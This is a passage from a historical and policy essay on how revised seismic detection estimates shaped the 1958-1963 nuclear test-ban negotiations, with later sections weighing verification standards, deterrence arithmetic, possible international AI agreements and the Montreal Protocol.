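| 1962 | Shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 cut from 100 to about 40 a year | Better earthquake records | Fewer false alarms |
| 1963 to early 1970s | Approximately zero unidentified events a year of 5 kt in the Soviet Union and China | Comparison of surface waves with body waves | Fewer false alarms, through a new test |
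| 1981 | Magnitude 4.75 in Nevada means about 10 kt, not 19 | Many more Nevada explosions | Miscalibration |
| 1992 | Magnitude 4.75 at Semipalatinsk means 2.5 kt | Data from Soviet tests | Test did not measure yield alone |

Some of these labels are debatable. Hardtack II, for example, revealed a miscalibration, but it also showed that first motion was a weak test. If seismologists cannot reliably read which way the ground first moved, they may be recording noise. American scientists at first treated this as a calibration problem and demanded a stronger signal, which raised the identification limit, but the lasting remedy was a different test.

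The changes also interacted. A small error in magnitude caused a large error in the number of false alarms, because it altered both the number of earthquakes that could pass for an explosion and the share that seismologists could identify. This helps explain why the experts' ranges were so unreliable. The Geneva range of 20 to 100 events a year spanned a factor of five, but Romney's lowest worldwide figure, a few months later, was seven times the top of that range. Romney's range for the Soviet Union and China was equally wide, and the figure seismologists eventually settled on was well below it.

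## What the new estimates did to the test-ban negotiations, 1959 to 1963

American, Soviet and British diplomats began negotiating a test ban in Geneva on October 31, 1958, with the experts' August report as their technical basis. All three countries soon stopped testing. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of the talks, and to renew the suspension each year if an inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on other kinds of disarmament. By the Christmas recess the diplomats had agreed on four articles of a treaty. When they returned in January, the American delegation announced that the report's estimates for underground explosions were wrong.

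### The meeting of December 30, 1958

American scientists had shown an early version of the Hardtack II results to the chief American and British negotiators around the end of November. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based partly on interviews with participants, write that nobody at the one-hour briefing thought the results very significant, because the changes lay within experimental error. The results looked more serious after a special panel and the President's Science Advisory Committee examined them. By December 30, when Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter discussed them with officials from the other agencies, some journalists had also heard about them.

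According to the State Department record, the officials worried that a newspaper would break the story. James Killian, the White House science adviser, wanted an announcement very soon, and a colleague pointed out that the American public regarded the Geneva report as authoritative. Herter replied that publishing first would make the Soviet delegation doubt American motives. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, supported him. McCone expected trouble with Congress if the story leaked but thought good faith with the Soviet side was worth the risk. They decided that Ambassador James Wadsworth would inform the Soviet delegation privately on Monday, January 5, and that the government would publish the measurements on Tuesday without drawing conclusions from them.

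The agencies agreed on little else. The State Department wanted to keep seeking a comprehensive ban with firm controls, and to drop Eisenhower's condition linking it to other disarmament, which the British thought they could not defend to the public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly opposed dropping the condition. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the best solution might be a threshold below which underground tests would remain legal. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, proposed to ban only tests that a control system could detect and identify, starting with atmospheric tests and leaving underground tests for later. McCone also feared that long negotiations would keep the United States from testing and still not produce a treaty.

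The Science Advisory Committee had prepared a list of alternatives that included nearly everything the United States proposed over the next five years. It suggested an atmospheric ban, a threshold, improvements to the network, or inspections of every unidentified event above 20 kt and a shrinking share of the smaller ones. The committee found no obvious level for a threshold. A limit of 20 kt would be fairly safe from cheating but would permit substantial weapons development, while a limit of 1 kt would permit little development but leave most events between 1 and 5 kt uninspected.

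Wadsworth predicted that the Soviet delegation would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data. Spurgeon Keeny, of Killian's staff, expected that the delegation would notice that the Western draft treaty now implied many more inspections and would therefore be willing to look for ways to reduce the number.

### Disclosure and refusal

On January 5, 1959, just before the formal session, Wadsworth gave the information to Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator. The Science Advisory Committee published a statement the same day, a day earlier than planned. The United States gave the conference a working paper that contained the higher count of unidentified earthquakes but no proposal for what the parties should do about it.

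Jacobson and Stein explain why the United States presented such damaging data without a remedy. Eisenhower felt the government had to tell the truth. Secrecy was also impractical, because many seismograms were public and opponents of a ban could have leaked the rest. And State Department officials doubted that the agencies could agree on any proposal the Soviet Union might accept.

Two days later Wadsworth asked for a technical working group to study the data, and Tsarapkin refused. He argued that somebody could always discover new information and that a political negotiation needed a fixed basis, in this case the experts' report. The organization that the treaty would create, he said, could deal with new findings later. He also predicted, correctly, that scientific progress would make detection easier, and he accused the Western powers of using the data to justify ten times as many inspections.

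Keeny had been right that the Soviet side would notice the number of inspections. The Western draft of December 1958 required inspectors to visit every unidentified event equivalent to 5 kt or more, and a fifth of the smaller ones. For the larger events alone, this meant 20 to 100 visits a year worldwide by the experts' estimate, but 1,500 by the Berkner panel's, or 300 with better instruments. On January 30 the Soviet delegation, rather than helping to reduce the number, included sending an inspection team in its list of decisions that would require the consent of all three nuclear powers. Jacobson and Stein think it would probably have demanded this veto anyway, though the new data must have strengthened its reluctance.

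Progress on the text almost stopped. The conference adopted four articles in its first 28 meetings, then none until the 72nd, when it hastily accepted three on the last day before the Easter recess. Wadsworth later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

The United States dropped the condition about other disarmament on January 19. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department gave way partly because they no longer expected an adequate treaty.

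### An atmospheric ban or a quota of inspections

On April 13, 1959, Eisenhower offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a choice. If the Soviet Union changed its position on the veto and on inspection, and agreed to discuss controls at high altitude, the West would continue to seek a comprehensive ban. Otherwise the parties could begin by banning tests in the atmosphere up to 50 km, and extend the ban as they solved the problems of control. McCone had proposed the phased ban in January on behalf of his commission. The State Department and the British insisted on keeping the comprehensive option.

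The proposed atmospheric ban was more intrusive than the one the three governments signed in 1963 because it would have required control posts on Soviet territory. Senator Albert Gore had argued months earlier that the United States could police such a ban with its own instruments. Khrushchev rejected the proposal on April 23 because it would allow weapons development to continue underground and in space.

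Instead, he accepted an annual quota of inspections. The Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov had privately raised the idea with the British negotiator early in the year, mentioning figures from about three to more than twenty. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then proposed it to Khrushchev in Moscow. Within the quota, one side could demand an inspection whenever instruments recorded a suspicious event, and the other could not veto it. Tsarapkin said the number would have to be small and set by political agreement, not as a percentage of earthquakes.

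Under a quota, the number of inspections would not depend on the count of unidentified events, so revising the count would no longer change what the Soviet Union had to accept. It would still change how much protection the inspections gave, so McCone opposed the idea. He argued that the question was technical and that experts should decide it, while the State Department called it political. It was both, because seismologists could estimate how many explosions a quota might miss but could not decide how many misses were tolerable. In May the Western leaders agreed to explore a quota, provided its size had some relation to what the network could detect.

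Albert Latter's decoupling theory meanwhile raised a doubt that better earthquake statistics could not remove. The government did not publish the theory until December 1959, so its officials could not use it in public for most of the year. Critics of the ban publicly cited the Hardtack II data, though many of them worried more about cavities. According to the State Department, Killian called the cavity "the most significant problem in the underground picture" at a meeting of senior officials in the second half of 1959. British scientists accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could build a large enough hole. They also rejected an American panel's figures for the chance that inspectors would find evidence of a violation, and thought it unwise to show the figures to the Soviet side.

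### The second technical working group

In November 1959, ten months after the disclosure, the Soviet Union agreed to let scientists discuss the new data, on the condition that their formal task would be to draft criteria for deciding which events inspectors could visit. The diplomats took another three weeks to agree on the wording. The second technical working group (the first had dealt with explosions at high altitude) then met 21 times between November 25 and December 18. James Fisk led the American delegation, Fedorov the Soviet and William Penney the British.

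The Americans wanted to reassess the network the experts had designed in 1958. The Soviet scientists treated the 1958 report as binding and, judging by their conduct, had been instructed not to accept anything that made the network look less effective.

The Soviet scientists first challenged the instruments. They said that the Benioff seismographs the Americans had used to record Hardtack II did not meet the 1958 specifications, and that the data therefore had no bearing on the proposed network. In the second week the two delegations discovered that the English and Russian texts of the specifications differed. The Americans had a seismograph built to the Soviet reading and installed it in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading recorded the first motion much less clearly than the other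 one. Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet scientists still maintained their objection.

Using the transcripts, the historian Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the choice of stations mattered more. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude two Californian stations with unusually low readings and every station in the shadow zone, which he put at 1,100 to 2,500 km from the explosions. The Americans used all the readings, and their statistician, John Tukey, accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. Riznichenko's concern was reasonable, but a rule for excluding data is suspect when the person proposing it already knows which way it will shift the result.

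The largest explosion, Blanca, had a magnitude of 4.8 with all the stations included and 5.1 with Riznichenko's exclusions. The two sides also fitted different formulas to the readings, which gave a 1 kt explosion a magnitude of 3.65 for the Americans and 4.2 for the Soviets. Murphy's formula of 1981 gives 3.92, almost exactly halfway between them. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be at least as large as a 1 kt explosion. The Soviet scientists first put the number at 7,400 and then, in their final report, at 3,000. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000, so the two sides used the same explosions to revise that number in opposite directions.

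Hans Bethe and Albert Latter presented decoupling in the second week. According to Jacobson and Stein, and contrary to what critics of the 1958 conference said, Bethe had given a paper there concluding that a cavity could not muffle an explosion. He now had to say that this was wrong. Bethe favoured a test ban, and he later recalled feeling "deeply embarrassed" at implying that the Russians might cheat on such a scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. Jacobson and Stein say that the Soviet side eventually conceded the theory and denied only that it would work in practice, but Barth says they dismissed it as speculation to the end.

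The Americans also had doubts about inspection itself. During Hardtack II, the Stanford Research Institute had studied how inspectors might confirm a hidden explosion, and found they would have a fairly small chance of recovering radioactive debris. Fisk's delegation raised this without stressing it, and none of the group's formal reports mentioned it.

The Americans objected that the draft Soviet criteria would have classified the Logan and Blanca explosions as earthquakes, and Fedorov objected that the draft American criteria left most recorded events under suspicion. The scientists signed only a short procedural report with four annexes. One annex listed the network improvements they agreed on, and the other three gave the separate views of the three delegations.

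Barth finds that each scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. But the British agreed with most of the American conclusions and did not endorse those on magnitude and the number of earthquakes. Some Americans were uneasy about these too. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that seismologists had good counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. He said that extrapolating from these to the Soviet Union introduced more uncertainty than the whole change due to Hardtack II, and that the United States had "probably" overemphasized Hardtack II's importance.

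### The limit at magnitude 4.75

After the scientists failed to solve the problem, the diplomats looked for a treaty that did not depend on a solution. On February 11, 1960, the United States proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, in space as far out as the parties could agree on controls, and underground above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 19 kt. If the Soviet Union accepted the American criteria, inspectors would visit 30 percent of the unidentified events above the limit. If not, they would visit 20 percent of all the events the network located. The United States calculated that either rule would mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

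These numbers depended heavily on the design of the network. In April Richard Latter of RAND told Congress that with 21 stations in the Soviet Union there would be 53 unidentified events a year above the limit, and therefore 16 inspections under the 30 percent rule. Adding stations in other countries would reduce the figures to 28 and 8. Adding four stations inside the Soviet Union instead would reduce them to 20 and 6. So under the American rule, four more stations would have justified fewer inspections than the United States was still demanding in 1963.

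Tsarapkin complained that the scientists had failed to agree on magnitude, and that smaller tests would continue. But on March 19 he accepted the limit, on condition that the three powers also refrained from smaller underground tests while their scientists carried out a joint research programme. He thought the programme might take four or five years.

McCone opposed accepting this. James Douglas, the new deputy secretary of defense, argued that stationing inspectors inside the Soviet Union would be worth more to the United States than further tests. Eisenhower agreed with Douglas, and on March 29 he and Macmillan offered a voluntary moratorium on the smaller tests.

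Jacobson and Stein judge that by the time the conference adjourned on May 12 for a summit meeting in Paris, the three powers had a treaty framework that all three could accept. They had not settled the size of the quota, the length of the moratorium, or what would happen if the moratorium ended before the research had succeeded. The last question was difficult because there might never be a remedy for decoupling. The Western governments wanted to be free to test again when the moratorium ended. Tsarapkin feared that a government could obstruct the research, wait for the moratorium to end, and then declare itself free to test.

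### The end of the moratorium

Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, and the Paris summit collapsed over the affair within days of opening. The Geneva talks resumed, but without the momentum of the spring. In July the Soviet Union finally named its quota of three inspections a year.

President Kennedy took office in January 1961, and his administration was the first to propose a complete draft treaty. That March the Soviet delegation demanded that three administrators, one from each bloc and one from the neutral countries, run the control organization jointly, which would have given each a veto. The Berlin crisis worsened over the summer, and East Germany began building the Wall in August. At the end of the month the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing Western threats and French nuclear tests, and on September 1 it did so in the atmosphere.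 The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. The Geneva conference adjourned for good in January 1962.

### Seven inspections against three

The table gives the main positions on inspections in the Soviet Union.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| December 1958 to January 1959 | Every unidentified event of 5 kt or more, and a fifth of the smaller ones | A veto over each inspection |
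| April 1959 | A quota under study | A small quota, with no number |
| 1960 | About 20 a year | Three a year |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 a year | Three a year, then none |
| Early 1963 | Eight to ten a year, then seven | Three a year |

The number of inspections the United States demanded fell as seismology improved and the expected count of unidentified Soviet events above the magnitude 4.75 limit dropped to 10 to 15 a year. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, a comprehensive one with inspections and a partial one without. The Soviet Union rejected both. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, apparently believing that an American negotiator had said this would be enough. The negotiator denied saying so.

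The remaining gap of four inspections was political rather than technical. Under the rule the United States had proposed in 1960, 10 to 15 events would now have produced a quota of three to five inspections (30 percent), close to the Soviet offer. The comparison is rough, because a comprehensive treaty would also have covered weaker events, which are more numerous. But the American number had to satisfy the Senate as well as the seismologists, and Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have ratified the comprehensive treaty even if the Soviet Union had accepted it. Agreement on a number would not have been enough either, because the Soviet delegation would not discuss how an inspection would work until the West accepted its figure.

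American negotiators went to Moscow in July 1963 with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban first. Khrushchev had by then withdrawn his offer of inspections, and within two weeks the three powers had settled on a partial treaty. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. It does not provide for control posts or inspectors, and each party relies on its own instruments. The foreign ministers signed it on August 5, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. More than 100 other countries signed by the end of the year, but France and China refused.

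The preamble to the 1963 treaty states the aim of ending all tests, but testing moved underground, and both the United States and the Soviet Union set off more nuclear explosions after the treaty than before it. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kt, which Barth describes as only a marginal restriction. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996.

### How much the reversal caused

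The main argument that the new estimates wrecked a comprehensive ban is that they delayed the negotiations. The negotiators spent January 1959 to May 1960 recovering from the disclosure, and they reached a framework just as the U-2 affair was destroying the political conditions for it. If the experts' report had stood, they might have reached that point a year earlier, while all three governments were observing the moratorium and relations were improving. The estimates also let officials in Washington who disliked a ban for other reasons oppose it on scientific grounds, and the prospect of hundreds of inspections confirmed Soviet suspicions that the West wanted to open up their country.

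But it is far from certain that the parties would have used that year to conclude a treaty. When Wadsworth disclosed the data, they had not agreed on who would staff the control posts or whether one power could block the organization's decisions. The American government had never decided how small an explosion it needed to detect. Jacobson and Stein observe that technical talks suited both sides of a divided administration, since supporters of a ban could hope the talks would find a solution and opponents could hope they would break down. Without the Hardtack II data, these officials would probably have found another reason to postpone the decision.

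Powerful groups on both sides also had reasons unrelated to seismology to resist a comprehensive ban. In Moscow, many officials regarded inspection as espionage, and the U-2 flight must have strengthened that belief. In Washington, senior officials met in the second half of 1959 to discuss the report of an advisory panel, which had found that contained underground shots could meet most of the major objectives of testing. According to the State Department, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy said at the meeting that the United States would get along all right if it could go on testing underground. Such officials had little reason to regret a treaty that covered only the atmosphere. Jacobson and Stein approvingly cite the view of Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that political and military conservatism on both sides prevented a comprehensive ban.

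The agreement of spring 1960 is good evidence that the reversal did not by itself make agreement impossible. The scientists had just failed completely to reconcile their estimates, yet within five months the diplomats had found a way around the dispute by combining a threshold, a quota and a moratorium. The events of 1962 and 1963 support the same conclusion. If seismic uncertainty had been the main obstacle, the better estimates should have largely removed it. They helped to bring the American demand down from 20 inspections to seven, but the Soviet figure was three both before and after the earthquake counts fell.

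## The view that an agreement should cover only what can be measured reliably

In December 1958 H. S. Vance, acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the State Department that a treaty should prohibit "only those tests which are detectable and identifiable". He judged the Geneva experts' control system adequate for the atmosphere, where most fallout came from, but seriously limited underground and at very high altitude. The Commission therefore planned for a ban on atmospheric tests, and Vance wanted to offer joint experiments on detecting the other kinds in the meantime. He argued that the United States should never loosen its demands for control before narrowing the ban to match. The State Department filed his letter with the record of the December 30 meeting. The partial test ban of 1963 came close to what he had asked for.

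Edward Teller defended the same rule with an argument about evasion. In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of Daedalus, he wrote that "establishing laws which cannot or will not be enforced favors the lawless element". He argued that concealment had advanced much faster than detection over the previous two years, although the United States had spent only about $3 million on concealment and $20 million on detection. Seismology, in his view, was an old science that had already made its easy gains, while muffling explosions was a new one. He compared studying detection alone to practising chess under a rule that black must not move. Teller expected more methods of evasion to emerge. Energy-absorbing material in a cavity might weaken the signal by a factor of several thousand, instead of 300. Several charges fired together might imitate the irregular signal of an earthquake, and a ring of charges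 twenty miles from a central point would send inspectors to the wrong place.

In *The Goal of Peace* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), Teller proposed stopping tests in the atmosphere, without a treaty if necessary, and signing treaties on other tests once there were reliable ways to check them.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI in 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Its *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking with Beijing without signing an agreement. It favours crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits, on the grounds that a compliant AI research programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules, and that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage by which navies once measured battleships. This advice is stricter than Vance's, but it follows from his rule if nobody can reliably measure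 anything about AI that is worth limiting.

### Three premises

The argument relies on the assumptions that undetected cheating benefits the cheater, that a wrong estimate falsely reassures honest parties, and that a bad agreement is hard to leave.

The best evidence about cheating is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned weapons its parties had no system for inspecting. As the R Street Institute recounts, the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. It is less clear how much the treaty helped the Soviet Union do this. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the treaty was not what restrained the United States, and without a treaty the Soviet Union could have built its weapons openly. An agreement puts the honest side at a disadvantage only if that side would otherwise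 have done what the agreement bans. In the case of nuclear testing, Teller thought the United States would have used further tests to develop lighter warheads and a cheaper missile force that could survive an attack. But according to the State Department, the Bethe panel could not agree in 1958 whether a halt to testing would be a net military advantage or disadvantage to the United States.

The reward for cheating also depends on what a state can achieve without being noticed. The National Academies concluded in 2012 that remote sensors had essentially no chance of detecting the smallest nuclear experiments, but could not identify any significant advantage a state would gain from explosions below one ton. Russia might learn something from such tests that would help it maintain its existing warheads. A hidden biological weapons programme is far more dangerous, so the premise is stronger for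 some technologies than for others.

The events of 1958 support the premise about false assurance. If the diplomats had signed a treaty that August, Western governments would have believed that they could identify explosions as small as 5 kt, but their own scientists soon raised that limit to 20 kt. Estimates can also be too pessimistic. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records that on December 10, 1958, Teller told Strauss, the former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that tests as large as 20 kt could now pass undetected. In fact the new data had weakened identification far more than detection, and an event that is detected but not identified still gives inspectors somewhere to look. Vance's rule keeps a government from signing a treaty because of an optimistic estimate, but not from rejecting a workable one because of a pessimistic estimate.

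On leaving an agreement, the R Street Institute cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. After Japan withdrew in 1934, the other parties found that years of planning within the limits had shaped their navies around rules Japan no longer accepted. This is good evidence that a party can leave a treaty and still feel its effects, but it gives little support for covering only what can be measured, since tonnage was measurable and Japan left openly. The end of the testing moratorium in 1961 suggests that parties can also leave quickly.

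### Who decides what is reliable enough

The main objection to the rule is that measurement yields only probabilities, and someone has to choose which probability counts as reliable. The National Academies illustrate this with the international seismic network as it stood in 2007. In hard rock, in regions that transmit seismic waves well, the network had a 90% chance of detecting an explosion of 90 tons. An evader who wanted a 90% chance of escaping detection would have had to stay below about 35 tons. A government that insists on near-certain detection will therefore put the network's limit at 90 tons, while one that only wants to make cheating unattractive can put it at about 35.

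Eisenhower's science advisers had made the same point in December 1958, when they wrote that how far a system would deter tests was a judgment "which cannot be made on technical grounds alone". *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a later paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, leaves the acceptable level of risk to "political and military judgments". A government cannot avoid the choice by demanding certainty. Allan Krass points out in SIPRI's *The politics of verification* that evidence can prove a violation but never complete compliance, and that a more sensitive system also produces more false alarms.

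The political scientist Nancy Gallagher develops this objection in a history of the test ban, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). She argues that earlier scholars wrongly treated disputes over verification as a by-product of other disputes. Judging whether a rival is cooperating is a political problem in its own right, because no authority stands above the parties to decide it. Officials also use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. In her account, governments agree when the important players at home and abroad want an accord and think that workable verification will not be too burdensome. They fail to agree partly because adversarial inspection gives each side more reason to cheat or spy, and partly because opponents of the accord deliberately make these difficulties worse.

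There is good evidence for the last claim. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Krass reports that Nixon told Gerard Smith, his chief negotiator in the first strategic arms talks, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later negotiations to limit nuclear testing, accuses opponents of a ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw.

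Teller's opposition did not depend on the Hardtack II data. According to Physics Today, he and Ernest Lawrence had warned Eisenhower in 1957 that the Soviet Union could cheat with clandestine tests. TIME's *Beware the Atomic Bootlegger* reported his January 1958 argument in *Foreign Affairs* that a test was easy to notice only if a country carried it out in the most obvious way. It is therefore doubtful that better instruments would have changed his mind, but he could still have been right about evasion, which the Geneva experts had treated much too lightly.

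### Every violation or the important ones

American officials later tried to define a workable standard. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that verification experts avoided the word "verifiability", which implied a certainty nobody could attain. They asked instead whether verification was adequate, and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to high. The report cites Harold Brown's testimony on SALT II, a treaty on strategic weapons. Brown had worked on the Bethe panel's estimates and was by then secretary of defense.

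According to the CIA's *SALT II*, adequate verification of that treaty meant that the United States could detect a secret attempt to deploy weapons in strategically significant numbers, and lesser trends that showed an intention to abandon the limits, early enough to protect itself. It did not have to notice every small departure from the text. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes a similar standard, the Baker-Nitze test, which American verification officials have traditionally used. A system passes if it can detect violations that are militarily significant, alone or in total, in time for an appropriate response.

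This standard can allow an agreement that a demand for perfect detection would rule out. If an experienced nuclear power learns little from a 35-ton explosion, a treaty can rely on a monitoring network that usually misses one. The standard is harder to meet when a single violation matters a great deal. New Paradigms Forum suggests that the margin for error in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is quite small, presumably because a country's first few bombs matter far more than a superpower's next few. AI may be similar. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that a system which detects a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning (Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*).

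### How a modest chance of detection can deter

A system that would probably miss any one violation can still deter a government from cheating. At the meeting of December 30, 1958, John Irwin of the Defense Department said that random inspections would protect the United States fairly well, because the Soviet side could not know which events inspectors would visit. The science advisers' sliding scale of inspections relied on the same idea, since inspectors would visit only 2% of unidentified events between 1 and 5 kt.

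Suppose that monitors have a 30% chance of catching each secret test. A single test then has a 70% chance of going unseen. If each result is independent of the others, the chance that a whole series of n tests goes unseen is 0.7 multiplied by itself n times, or

(1 − 0.3)^n.

The chance that the monitors miss every test is about 17% for five tests and just under 3% for ten. A country that needs ten tests to develop a weapon is therefore almost certain to be caught, even though the monitors miss most of the tests.

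Whether that deters the country depends on the penalty. If a cheater gains nothing from a series in which monitors detect any test, deterring a single test takes a penalty more than 2.3 times the value of success (the 0.7 chance of escaping detection divided by the 0.3 chance of being caught). Deterring a series of five tests takes a penalty of only about a fifth of the value of success. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, stresses that detection has to lead to clear and assured consequences. Teller doubted that it would, since other nations might not believe evidence from spies.

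The calculation holds only if the chances of detecting each test are independent, and a careful evader would try to make them dependent. The obvious way is to use the same method and site every time, so that if the first test escapes detection, the others probably will too. Suppose the evader's cavity is equally likely to be good, with a 5% chance of detection per test, or poor, with a 55% chance. The average is still 30%, but a long series is much safer for the evader than it would be if the tests were independent.

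| Number of tests | Chance that all go unseen, if independent | Chance that all go unseen, if they share a cavity of unknown quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% |

Nearly all the remaining chance in the last column comes from the possibility that the cavity is good. The evader could improve the odds further by testing the cavity first with conventional explosives, or by setting off several devices at once so that monitors have only one event to detect.

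An error in the monitors' estimate has a similar effect because it applies to every test in the series. In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting 30% of unidentified events. This would have given a 30% chance of catching each explosion only if inspectors chose the events at random and every inspection of a real explosion found proof. If half of those inspections failed, the chance would fall to 15%, and the chance of missing all ten explosions in a series would rise from about 3% to about 20%.

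Deterrence is also weakest for a country that needs only one test. The National Academies note that nuclear powers have historically needed several tests to gain confidence in a new weapon, but that a single test might let a nuclear power confirm a repair, or let a new nuclear state confirm that its first design works.

### Better monitoring and the secrets it reveals

Daley argues that better instruments could make an AI agreement harder to reach, although people who want to wait for reliable measurement usually assume the opposite. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain amount of computation. Inspectors checking a declaration might ask about a data centre's chips, how they are connected, its network traffic and the training work itself. They could also learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise computing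 power, which buildings are used for national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

AI would make such leaks worse, because it can draw conclusions from data that look harmless. Monthly totals, combined with power consumption and hiring records, might reveal a laboratory's schedule for developing models. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data that inspectors have stored. It therefore restricts what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt and demand stricter checks, which makes the inspected country more worried about spying.

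The Cold War offers precedents on both sides. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* describes how American antennas picked up the radio data that Soviet missiles transmitted during test flights. The data helped to measure a missile's payload, which SALT II limited, and its accuracy, which the treaty did not. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union learned through espionage how good the American antennas were, and began to encrypt the data. Satellite photographs were just as useful for choosing targets, yet the Soviet Union dropped its objections to them in 1963, most likely because it wanted satellites of its own. Missile silos are also much harder to hide from a camera than a signal is to encrypt. The buildings and power supply of a large data centre resemble the silos, while its records of what the chips computed resemble the radio data. Daley's worry is therefore most serious for the records, which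 inspectors would need to tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one.

His main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only whether a party has complied, and to let the inspected party check that nothing else is revealed. He cites research that has reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but considers it conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state.

### The holders' reply

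People who think an agreement should cover only what can be measured reliably can accept much of this. Even if the standard is political, it need not be arbitrary. Daley, summarising Gallagher, grants that instruments have detection limits and that false alarms have measurable rates, which rule out some claims on either side. The Heritage Foundation (2019) complains that the United States had no common standard for telling a good deal from a bad one when it negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The natural remedy is to set the standard before talks begin, which would restrain an agreement's opponents as well as its supporters.

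They can also object to overlooking small violations. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the number and kind of infractions reveal how an adversary regards the whole agreement, and what it may do next. Ford, a conservative, adds in the exchange *Wellen and Ford* that a country which trusted its rival would hardly need arms control. Because it signs treaties with rivals it distrusts and expects to keep them itself, it has to be very sure that the other side will too. A current example is the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* explains that states can describe borderline activities as experiments, which turns disputes over definitions into disputes over intent. A treaty that banned only tests above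 a measurable size would have avoided some of these accusations, but it would also have made smaller tests legal.

Their best reply is that the deterrence calculation needs a trustworthy estimate of the chance of detection. In 1959 no such estimate existed for underground tests. The partial test ban did not depend on one, and the later revisions in seismology did not affect it, because monitors do not rely on seismic waves to detect explosions in the air.

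The drawback was that underground testing continued. Teller had guessed in 1960 that reliable detection methods, if they were possible at all, would take about ten years to develop. He was roughly right about identification, though not about decoupling. Yet a comprehensive ban took another quarter of a century. Neither Vance's letter nor Teller's two essays had specified how good detection would have to become before the United States should sign.

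## The view that an agreement should be signed early and revised as the science changes

If governments wait for reliable measurement before signing an agreement, nothing limits the danger in the meantime. A second group therefore advises them to sign an agreement based on the best estimates they have, and to include a procedure for changing the limits later. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin suggested something similar in 1959, when he wanted to leave new seismic findings to the future test-ban organization. But the old estimates suited his side, and the Western governments did not take up the idea.

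Governments tried this approach with ozone. In September 1987 they signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, and halons, which are related chemicals that contain bromine. Less than three years later they replaced its main limit, a 50% cut in CFCs, with a complete phase-out. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century* (2001) that the treaty was deliberately designed as "a dynamic process of narrowing the ranges of uncertainties". He is not a neutral source, but the record of the forecasts supports what he says about the uncertainty.

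### Forecasts that fell before the treaty and a hole that no model predicted

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to that height intact, and there the radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the cycle, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of a 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues treat this cycle as established. They were much less sure how much ozone would disappear, because other gases speed the cycle up or slow it down. Hydroxyl radicals, for example, release chlorine from a compound that doesn't harm ozone, but they also bind nitrogen dioxide, which destroys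 ozone too. When chemists remeasured the reactions that control hydroxyl, the forecasts for CFCs and high-flying aircraft moved in opposite directions.

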